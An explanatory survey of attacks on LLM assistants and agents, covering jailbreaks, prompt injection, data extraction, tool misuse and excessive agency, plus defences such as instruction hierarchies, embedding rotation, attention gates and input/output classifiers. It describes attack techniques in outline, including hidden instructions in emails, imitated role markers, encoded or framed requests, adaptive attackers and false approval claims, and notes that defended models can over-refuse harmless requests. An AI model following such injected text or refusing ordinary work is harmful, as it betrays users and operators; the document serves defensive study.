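# Jailbreaking, excessive agency, sensitive data extraction and tool misuse compared

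## Models that follow instructions, and the four kinds of abuse

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to continue text and then to follow instructions in ordinary language. LLMs power chatbots and, increasingly, assistants that read mail, search files and make payments on someone's behalf. Because they follow plain-language instructions, anyone who can get text to one can try to steer it, often without breaking any software. Four terms cover much of this abuse. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Sensitive data extraction means getting a model to reveal or send out information that the recipient has no right to. Excessive agency means that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Tool misuse means using a tool the model is allowed to call for a purpose that nobody with the authority to decide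 has approved. A fifth term, prompt injection, often appears alongside these and means placing text in front of a model so that the text overrides what the developer or user asked for.

The terms refer to different kinds of thing. Jailbreaking is defined by the limit that someone crosses, extraction and tool misuse by their outcomes, and prompt injection by the route into the system. Excessive agency is a condition of the system that may exist for months before anything goes wrong. Several of these terms can therefore apply to a single incident.

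### One stream of text

A model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and produces its output one token at a time. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the model only predicts the most likely next token from the text so far. A model's context is all the text it reads before producing its next output, whoever wrote it. This may include a company's rules, a customer's question, a web page and the model's own earlier replies. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the model receives all of this as one continuous stream.

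Developers label each piece of text in the stream with a role, which shows whether it came from the system, the user, the model or a tool. The developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, come before the user's messages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, divides this layer of instructions into "system" messages from OpenAI and "developer" messages from whoever builds the application.

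OpenAI also ranks roles by authority. System messages override developer instructions, which override user instructions. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages rank lowest, with "No Authority". A model should treat a web page as information and ignore any instructions in it, unless someone with higher authority has told it to follow them.

The application sets the role labels, so a stranger's email arrives correctly marked as tool output. Training determines whether the model then treats the email only as information. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully match the document, and David C notes that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

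### From text to tool calls

A model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer lists tools in the context, with a description and the syntax for each. The model can then write a tool call, a structured request such as "send this email", which ordinary software carries out. The software adds the result to the context as a message with the tool role, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a message marked as its last. A model running in this loop is an agent. OpenAI's document calls for extra care here because some calls, like sending an email or deleting a file, are difficult or impossible to undo.

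Suppose a small online kitchenware shop gives its staff an assistant with four tools. One reads the mail that customers and strangers send to the shop's public address, one searches the customer files, one sends mail, and one issues refunds. An employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's complaints. The model's context holds this request and the system prompt, which contains information such as the refund policy and the list of tools. The model writes a call to the mail reader, and the software fetches a message from a customer whose kettle arrived cracked and adds it to the context. The model then writes a call to search for the order number, another to issue a refund, and a third to email an apology, and stops.

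This useful morning's work took four tool calls, and the refund depended on text that someone outside the firm had partly written.

### What each abuse looks like at the firm

Suppose an employee with a grudge asks the assistant for a message that impersonates a customer's bank and asks the customer for her password. The model refuses, but the employee rewords the request several times and eventually gets the message. This is a jailbreak. The attacker was the user, whose instructions the assistant is meant to follow, and the attack needed no tool, customer file or outsider.

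Sensitive data extraction doesn't require a forbidden topic. For example, a stranger claims to have lost an order confirmation, and the model replies with another customer's home address. Safety training may not stop the model from sharing addresses in general, since the firm's staff routinely ask for them, but this reply is a leak because of who received it.

Excessive agency can cause harm without an attacker. If the refund tool accepts any amount and pays at once, the assistant could misread a decimal point and refund £4,000 on a £40 kettle. The misreading is an ordinary mistake, but the firm's setup made it expensive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives the usual three causes as excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Here, allowing refunds of any amount is an example of excessive permissions,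 and paying them without human approval is an example of excessive autonomy. A button for deleting customer records would be excessive functionality, because nobody handling complaints needs it.

If refunds were capped at £100, a fraudster who never bought anything could still persuade the assistant to pay out £60. This would be tool misuse, because the refund tool works as designed, the assistant is allowed to call it and the sum is within the limit, but the purpose is wrong. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* lists unsafe chains of tools, ambiguous instructions and manipulated tool outputs among the ways this can happen. It adds that failures in agents usually involve bad outcomes and rarely bad output. The fraudster's case fits, since the assistant's covering email could be perfectly polite even though the refund was wrong.

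Prompt injection could have produced several of these results. An incoming email might contain a line addressed to the assistant, perhaps invisible to the employee, and the assistant might follow it instead of the employee's request. This is indirect injection, in which the hostile text is in content the model reads, whereas in direct injection the user types it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

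If the hidden line led the assistant to mail the whole customer list to a stranger, the attacker would have used injection to make the assistant misuse its mail tool and to extract the customers' data. Excessive agency would probably be involved too, since answering complaints does not require the power to export every customer's details. Jailbreaking would not have to be involved, because safety training does not normally forbid sending a file. Not every jailbreak is an injection, either. Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as an injection only when the user's text impersonates a more privileged role.

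### Where the names come from

Most of this vocabulary comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the main security risks in software. On August 3, OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its list for LLM applications. SC Media reports that prompt injection ranks first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third, and that the order is based mainly on practitioners' judgement but was checked against recorded incidents. Excessive agency was sixth in the previous edition. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in an OWASP (2026) press release that AI was moving from models that generate content to agents that act, which may help explain its rise.

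Tool misuse comes from a separate list for agents, which OWASP (2025) published on December 9. It is the second entry, after the hijacking of an agent's goals. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, describes tool misuse as agents misusing legitimate tools to produce destructive outputs (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

The four names don't always match the entries on these lists. "Disclosure" includes accidents, such as one user seeing a confidential detail that another typed in earlier, whereas "extraction" suggests a deliberate attempt to get the data out. OWASP does use "extraction" in *Input threats*, its guide to attacks made through a model's inputs, which has a group of threats headed "Sensitive data extraction". OWASP also defines prompt injection broadly, as any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend,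 even if it comes from a legitimate user. Jailbreaking, a researchers' term, has no entry of its own on either list, and specialists still dispute the boundaries of it and some of the other terms.

### Attack success rates and repeated attempts

The standard measure of all these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Testers differ over what to count. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in which the tester allows several responses to each harmful request and counts the request as a success if any one of them succeeds. This gives the share of requests that succeed, which can be far higher than the share of responses that do.

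The choice of judge matters just as much. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. The same technique scored 2.7% when another language model graded whether the replies were specific and convincing. In 31 of 50 selected replies from one of the three models, the model had merely translated the request back into English. Because of differences like these, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates often cannot support the conclusions drawn from comparing them.

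A low rate can also give false comfort, because attackers may try again. Let q be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − q, and the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times. So the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 1% and n at 100, this comes to about 63%. Nguyen and colleagues observed the effect of repetition with Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. They gave it 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak, and none succeeded on a single try. When they sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request, the grading model found at least one success for half of the requests, although some of the answers were incoherent or off topic.

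The formula holds only if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Tests on commercial models suggest that these conditions are often not met. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan for an earlier Anthropic model, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives July 2026 figures for a later Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. NIST ran five hijacking tasks 25 times each against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The last column below applies the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

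| Model tested | Source | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | NIST | 57% | 80% in 25 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schneier on Security | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Schneier on Security | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

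Every measured figure is lower than the formula gives. The most likely reason is that some targets are harder than others, and NIST found that hijacks succeeded far more often on some of its five tasks than on others. Suppose that attacks succeed 2% of the time on half the requests in a test and never succeed on the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is still 1%, but a hundred attempts at each request will succeed on only about 43% of the requests, because repetition doesn't help with the second half. Attempts can also depend on one another. If a model is set to always give the same answer to the same text, repeating an attack adds no chance of success.

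In an adaptive attack, however, the attacker learns from failure and repeatedly revises the attempt against the particular defence, so q rises. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute together developed new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet using one set of tasks and tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack had a success rate of 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

Operators have some control over n. The OWASP guide to input threats recommends limiting how often each user can query a model. Its example is an attack that needs 10,000 queries, which would take about a week at one query a minute. A limit like this doesn't stop attackers, but it slows them down and gives the operator time to notice. It helps much less against an attack that needs only fifteen emails.

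## Why these attacks need no software flaw

Most break-ins depend on a mistake in a program, which its developers can find and correct. An attacker who hides a line in a customer's email may not need one. The mail reader fetches the message properly, the application labels it correctly, and the mail tool sends exactly what the model specifies. The attack succeeds because the model treats the hidden line as an instruction. Leaking text memorised in training is a partial exception, since it depends more on recall than on following instructions. Databases once had a similar problem, for which engineers found a fix that works.

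### How a database separates commands from data

Many websites look up information by sending commands to a database in a language called SQL. Suppose the kitchenware shop's site shows customers their account balance when they type a user name. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* gives an example of unsafe code for this kind of lookup. The program contains the first part of a command to retrieve the balance for a particular user name. It adds whatever the visitor typed to the end and sends the result to the database as a single string of characters.

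This works with an ordinary name. But the database works out the structure of the command from the whole string, and certain characters, such as quotation marks, indicate where a value ends. A visitor can therefore type a name, a quotation mark and a further condition, and the database will treat the condition as part of the command. If the condition is always true, the database returns every customer's balance.

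A parameterised query prevents this by fixing the command before the visitor's text arrives. The developer writes the command with a question mark in place of the name:

SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?

The program then passes the visitor's text separately, as the value for the question mark, so the database never treats it as an instruction. If the text contains quotation marks and extra conditions, the database searches for a customer whose user name is that entire string and finds nobody.

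Parameterised queries can't use a question mark to stand for a table name or a sort order, so OWASP advises developers to have the program choose these from a list of permitted options. Developers also have to use parameterised queries, and SQL injection persists where somebody hasn't applied a known fix. In 2024 the US agencies CISA and the FBI issued an alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*, after attacks through a file-transfer product affected thousands of organisations. MySQL, a widely used database, had offered the fix since 2004. David C says SQL injection is now rare in websites, after a decade of leaks led to better defaults.

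### Why a model has no equivalent point to fix

A parameterised query works because the database determines what the command is at a definite step. A language model has no such step. It turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and passes them all through the same calculations. The word "refund" starts with the same embedding whether it comes from the shop's policy or a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a conventional model has to infer from the surrounding text whether a token is something to carry out or something to process.

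The shop also wants emails to affect what the assistant does. A customer who writes "please send the replacement to my work address" is giving an instruction, and a good assistant will probably follow it. A user name in a database query never needs to act as an instruction, so treating it only as data doesn't limit what the database can do.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the problem into a theorem. They ask how well any method could tell, from the model's internal numbers alone, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. Let D measure how far apart the numbers for trusted and untrusted text lie, from 0 if the two have identical distributions to 1 if they never overlap. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

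½ × (1 − D)

If D is 0.9, for example, even the best method would be wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text feeds into the same calculations that determine whether the model refuses a request or calls a tool, and that a finite amount of training can't cover every way of encoding the same content. They conclude from these three points that no mechanism working solely inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

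The theorem is weaker than it sounds. The raw embeddings obviously overlap, since words like "the" and "you" appear in both kinds of text. After the model mixes in information from the context, the two kinds might separate, but the proof assumes that they still overlap. An error rate above zero could also be very small. The theorem does not apply to several designs, including models that process trusted and untrusted text separately and systems in which an outside program authorises each tool call.

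Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, in which an attacker writes data into a computer's memory and gets the machine to run it as code. Engineers took about three decades to contain buffer overflows, by combining safer languages, hardware that prevents data from running as code, and several other defences. If the comparison holds, many partial measures are more likely to contain prompt injection than a single fix like the parameterised query.

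### The confused deputy

David C argues that developers should stop thinking of prompt injection as a form of code injection and treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts an older idea in computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

The original case happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler there, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics on its own use, so the operators gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging notes, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating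 system let it overwrite the billing records.

Every line of the compiler was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy argues that the compiler failed because it had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and had no way to show which it was using. It should have used only the user's authority to write debugging notes.

Tymshare first added a way for programs to switch explicitly between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. UT Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*, describe a present-day version in which the program that launches the compiler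 opens the debugging file itself and passes on the open file.

This repair is possible because the compiler uses its authority at identifiable places in its code. A programmer can find the line that writes debugging notes and make sure it uses only what the user supplied. The shop's assistant decides whether to issue a refund in a single calculation that combines the employee's request, the refund policy and the customer's email. No line of code records on whose behalf the model is acting, so a programmer has nothing to attach the right authority to.

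David C recommends managing the risk because he thinks no product can remove it. He says developers should reduce both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it could do, mainly with ordinary software that limits the system's actions. He cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes someone's text drops to that person's privileges. At the shop, an assistant that had just read a stranger's email could do only what the firm would let that stranger do. He suggests that an LLM may be the wrong tool if a firm can't tolerate the remaining risk.

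David C reasons that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions because it only ever predicts the next token. That step is open to question, because predicting text well can require a model to keep track of who wrote what, and training could in principle strengthen that ability until it worked as a boundary. Experiments would have to show whether it can do so reliably, and David C's own wording, that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated, allows for that possibility.

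### The instruction hierarchy, a trained preference

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI made an early attempt at such training in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full control of the machine, and proposed training models to respect a ranking of roles, much like the one in OpenAI's present rules.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes using examples to train a model to rank instructions. A request that fit the developer's wishes, such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish", was split into pieces placed at different ranks, and the model was trained to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, the model was trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. Every instruction in a web page or tool result was treated as conflicting.

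The resulting version of GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks better than a similarly trained model without these examples, with gains of up to 63% in one test. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though the training examples included no jailbreaks. The model also refused harmless requests more often on two tests where those requests were written to resemble attacks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

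This training method changes the model's internal numbers so that it is more likely to produce text that respects the ranking, but nothing enforces the ranking. If an email still leads the model to write a forbidden tool call, no part of the model checks the call against the email's rank and blocks it.

The preference has become stronger since 2024. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini against attacks generated during that training, and its average robustness score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They write that the behaviour is hard to teach because models can learn shortcuts, such as refusing too much, and because a model that fails to follow the ranking may have misunderstood an instruction.

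Models also become less reliable at prioritizing instructions by rank when there are more ranks. OpenAI reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two ranks. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 leading models on conflicts among many ranks, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%. The paper estimates that at least 80% is achievable, so impossible questions explain only part of the shortfall.

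Stronger training also makes mistakes in the surrounding software more harmful. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) warns that if that software mistakenly labels untrusted text as privileged, a model trained on the hierarchy will give that text more influence.

### Role confusion

When a model follows an instruction in a web page, it might have correctly identified the page as a tool result and followed the instruction anyway, or it might have misidentified the instruction as the user's. Ye and colleagues examined models' internals to find out which.

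They made five versions of each passage of ordinary web text by wrapping it in a different role label, for the system, the user, the model's private reasoning, the model's reply or a tool. They recorded the model's internal activity for each version and trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to identify the label from that activity. Since the text was identical in all five versions, the probe could learn only from differences the labels caused.

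Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. On average, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the labels were correct, and 83% when there were no labels. When the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's, the reasoning-style text still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The probe had learned only from labels, yet it responded to style, which suggests that the model represents labels and style in much the same way. In four models, user-style text scored between 76% and 88% as user text even under a tool label.

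This confusion predicts which attacks succeed. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least as the user's to 70% where it registered most.

Wording that raises the probe's score might also make an attack more effective in some other way, so this result alone doesn't show that confusion is the cause. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Ye and colleagues attacked several models with text that resembled the models' own reasoning, then repeated the attacks with the same argument restyled to remove the resemblance. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument seemed to matter little, since absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

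They conclude that models resist familiar attacks mainly because they have memorised what those attacks look like. That would explain why models with near-perfect benchmark scores still fail against people who keep trying new wording. However, they studied only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

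Role labels have some effect of their own. Developers mark roles with reserved tokens, which ordinary writing is not supposed to produce, and some attackers put imitations of these markers in a tool result. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found that these attacks succeed less often when the server converts the imitation into ordinary word fragments instead of the genuine reserved token, even though the text looks identical either way. Using fragments cut the success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four model families, but by only 8 points in the fourth, Qwen3-8B, because the model still recognised the imitation from its text.

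This is the closest measure within the model's input to a parameterised query, because the defender decides the conversion and the attacker can't alter it. But it covers only the markers, and an instruction that merely sounds like the user contains none. An attacker who searched for ordinary tokens with a similar effect also found them in three of the four families. Many operators also lack full protection. Of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 255 have settings under which the standard option leaves the markers around tool results unprotected.

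### Building the separation into the model

*ASIDE*, by Zverev and colleagues, tries to give models the distinction they lack between instructions and data by changing the embeddings. The application states which tokens are data, and the model rotates each pair of numbers in those tokens' embeddings by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "refund" in an email then starts out with a different embedding from "refund" in the shop's policy, and no wording in the email can undo the rotation.

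They tested this by placing an unrelated instruction in either the command or the data and checking whether the model followed it only when it was in the command. Scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of conventional models with the same training. The average attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1% on one benchmark and from 14.7% to 4.9% on another, so many attacks still worked. The models had received no training against attacks, so these figures show the effect of the rotation alone.

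The rotation marks which text is data, but the model still has to learn how to use that information. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) intervenes later, in attention, the process by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. A model has many attention heads, and each weights those tokens differently. The method gives each head a set of gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the weight it puts on trusted and untrusted text. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the employee's request and to a line in an email. With a gate of 0.9 on the request and 0.1 on the email, the request would get 90% of the head's attention and the email 10%. Other heads can still give the email a high weight, so the model can still summarise it.

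Shilov and colleagues tested the method against attackers they had trained by trial and error. On gpt-oss-20b, the strongest attacker succeeded 97% of the time with no defence and 85% against SecAlign, a leading defence that relies on further training. Against the gates, it succeeded 10% of the time. On Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from Meta, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%.

This is a large improvement, but an attacker with full access to the model's internals could still reach a 50% success rate on gpt-oss-20b by using about three times as much computing power. The Llama model's score for useful work on one agent benchmark, AgentDyn, also fell from 33.7% to 18.3%, though its scores on three others held roughly steady or rose. The gates made gpt-oss-20b worse at reporting attacks too. When asked to summarise emails and flag suspicious instructions, it flagged 3% of them, down from 11%.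 ASIDE did badly in the same agent tests because the models that used it mostly lost the ability to call tools.

The gates reduce the influence of untrusted text but don't eliminate it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that attackers can search automatically for cases where any such probabilistic separation fails. Shilov and colleagues describe their method as one part of a larger defence. It doesn't determine which sources deserve trust or suit tasks that require following outside instructions, such as installing a software package from its manual.

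### When the hostile text contains no instruction

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop some attacks. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The assistant may act on that factual claim even if it is false. An assistant that ignored all such claims would also ignore genuine approvals.

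Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to reply. Two injection classifiers did little better than chance at telling the versions apart. When the emails were given to Llama-3.3-70B and the user had asked only for a summary, the model sent a reply in 54% of cases with the false claim and 50% without it. The small difference suggests that the main problem here was the model's poor grasp of what the user had authorised, rather than the false claim. With SecAlign, the rates rose to 88% and 85%.

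False claims worked far more often when an attacker could refine them. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original emails succeeded in under 1% of cases, but an automated attacker that revised its emails after each failure succeeded in 96.7%.

They also argue that some of this is unavoidable. A refund request can look identical to the assistant whether the department head approved it or an attacker invented the approval. The assistant must then pay with the same probability, p, in both cases. It falls for the attack with probability p and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p, so lowering one error raises the other by the same amount.

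This holds for any decision-maker, including a human clerk, so it doesn't show a defect specific to language models. The argument also fails once the assistant can check the claim, for instance by looking up the approval in the firm's records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their proof doesn't establish how often such indistinguishable cases arise in practice. Still, the argument limits what research on separation can achieve. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can also corrupt the details of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, a forged invoice could cause an assistant that pays bills to enter the wrong account number.

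### Ordinary flaws in real exploits

These attacks don't require a software flaw, but many real exploits use one. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim et al., 2026) describes a 2023 case in AutoGPT, an early agent program. Text injected through outside content could lead the model to call a tool with a file path outside the agent's workspace and overwrite AutoGPT's own source files. The damage depended on the program's failure to check the path, a familiar kind of bug. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also combined injection with more conventional weaknesses.

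Companies can patch such flaws, and public databases record them. In October 2026, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2026) listed a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform. The flaw could have let a logged-in user insert content into an AI agent's instructions and run commands under other users' names. GitLab fixed it in three updated versions. A record from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security centre, classifies a flaw in Amazon's Kiro Web coding service as both prompt injection and command injection, a long-established category. Amazon has also addressed this flaw.

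Both records classify prompt injection as *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a category from MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The category places the fault in how a product builds its prompts, which causes the model to confuse a user's input with the developer's directions. This suits cases like GitLab's, where the developers could change how they assembled the text. It fits less well where the application labels everything correctly and the model still follows the wrong text.

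*ACaM* (2026) tested an automated method for finding weaknesses in agents and found that flaws allowing attackers to run code or expose credentials were the most severe, while indirect prompt injection was the most common. The method's largest source of false alarms was agents reading internal files, which outsiders could almost never alter. An indirect injection only works if an attacker can put text where the agent will read it, so closing a file to outsiders removes one route. The kitchenware shop can protect its internal files this way, but it can't close its public inbox, because the assistant's job is to read what strangers send.

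## Jailbreaking a model past its trained refusals

Blocking outsiders' access does not prevent most jailbreaks, because the attacker is usually the user. Only the model's refusal training and any filters the provider had added could keep the shop employee from getting the fake bank message.

### Why trained refusals leave gaps

Safety training comes after pretraining, when a model learns to continue text from a large collection of writing. Usually people or another model compare possible replies to a request, and the training makes the preferred reply more likely. If the preferred reply to a request for a fake bank message is a refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. But it can still write the message, because safety training changes what the model tends to do and leaves most of its abilities in place.

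Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why these refusals fail. The first is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing conflicts with the other two. For example, the request might include harmless-looking rules about the form of the reply that leave no room for an ordinary refusal. The model follows the rules, and once it has started an answer, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. Wei and colleagues tried one such set of rules on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 25% of them, and to none when they reversed the rules.

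The second explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form that its safety training never included. When Wei and colleagues put harmful requests into a common text encoding and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 complied with 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding.

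"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues that larger models won't solve either the conflict between training objectives or the gaps in what safety training covers. GPT-4's training method penalised the model for drifting too far from its pretrained behaviour, so the conflict was part of the method. More capable models also have more abilities for safety training to cover. Training against known attacks helps only with those attacks. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, refused every role-play attack and even a harmless question asked in the same way, but at least one of the 28 attacks tested on it succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests.

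These success rates are now out of date. The evidence for the explanations was also indirect, since Wei and colleagues couldn't examine the commercial models' training or internals. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two explanations as a hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the second explanation to combined attacks, hypothesizing that techniques a model resists separately may work together because the combination is less like anything in the safety training.

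### Families of technique

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) catalogued 116 jailbreak attacks in a survey of research on chatbots and agents. The main families overlap, and many attacks combine several. Framing attacks present the request as role play, fiction or legitimate professional work. Obfuscation attacks disguise the wording, for instance by encoding or translating it. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation in which each message looks fairly harmless. Attacks on reasoning surround the request with long, harmless reasoning, which can weaken the refusal. In automated search, a program, often another language model, keeps rewriting the request until a version works. Attackers who have the model's internal numbers can also calculate which added text would make a refusal less likely.

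Agents can also take in hostile text through tools, stored memories and messages from other agents. Mia and colleagues count such an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy.

### Grading a jailbreak

A model that stops refusing may still answer vaguely, change the subject or produce nonsense, none of which helps the attacker. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that gives no credit for such replies. The test has 313 harmful requests in six categories, including non-violent crime, disinformation and violence. The leading models of the time refused all of them when asked directly. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that replies would be easy to grade and publishing them would reveal little.

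Another language model then grades each reply. It records a refusal as 1 and anything else as 0. It also rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each on a scale from 1 to 5, which the test converts to a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A reply rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that complies but is neither specific nor convincing, since both leave the attacker with nothing usable.

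Souly and colleagues compared several graders with human judgements of 1,361 replies. One grader counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and it overrated jailbreaks by an average of 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale. The StrongREJECT grader overrated them by an average of 0.01.

Part of the gap arises because jailbreaks often make models less capable. To separate ability from willingness, Souly and colleagues tried 37 techniques on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. The techniques best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The same pattern appeared when they applied the techniques to harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) also found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that two attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with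 one and 49% with the other.

The damage varies a lot between techniques, though, and an attacker can choose among them. Most of the 37 techniques scored poorly on average, but picking the best one for each request gave scores of 0.95 to 0.99 on the three models that Souly and colleagues tested.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *JailMeter* that irrelevant text introduced by a jailbreak can distort StrongREJECT's ratings. Their method removes this text, then judges whether the rest fully answers the original question. It matched human labels for 97.27% of 330 replies, none of which contained an obvious refusal. Neither method directly checks whether the answer is correct, which matters a great deal if the attacker can't tell.

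### Screening inputs and outputs

Providers can also run separate classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories, to block harmful exchanges even when the main model would comply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version. The researchers started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of content to allow and block. For example, its rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but block advice on purifying restricted chemicals.

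A model that had not been trained to refuse then wrote example questions and answers of both kinds. Sharma and colleagues added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques, and trained two classifiers on the results. One checked the user's input. The other estimated, after each token the model produced, how likely the complete reply was to be harmful, and stopped the reply if the estimate rose too high.

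Sharma and colleagues wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most of the harmful questions in a subject. They invited 405 people to look for one against a model guarded by a classifier, and offered up to $15,000. The participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success depended on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

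However, the long human test used a prototype that also refused many harmless requests. A later version, which did not go through that test, was much more practical. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

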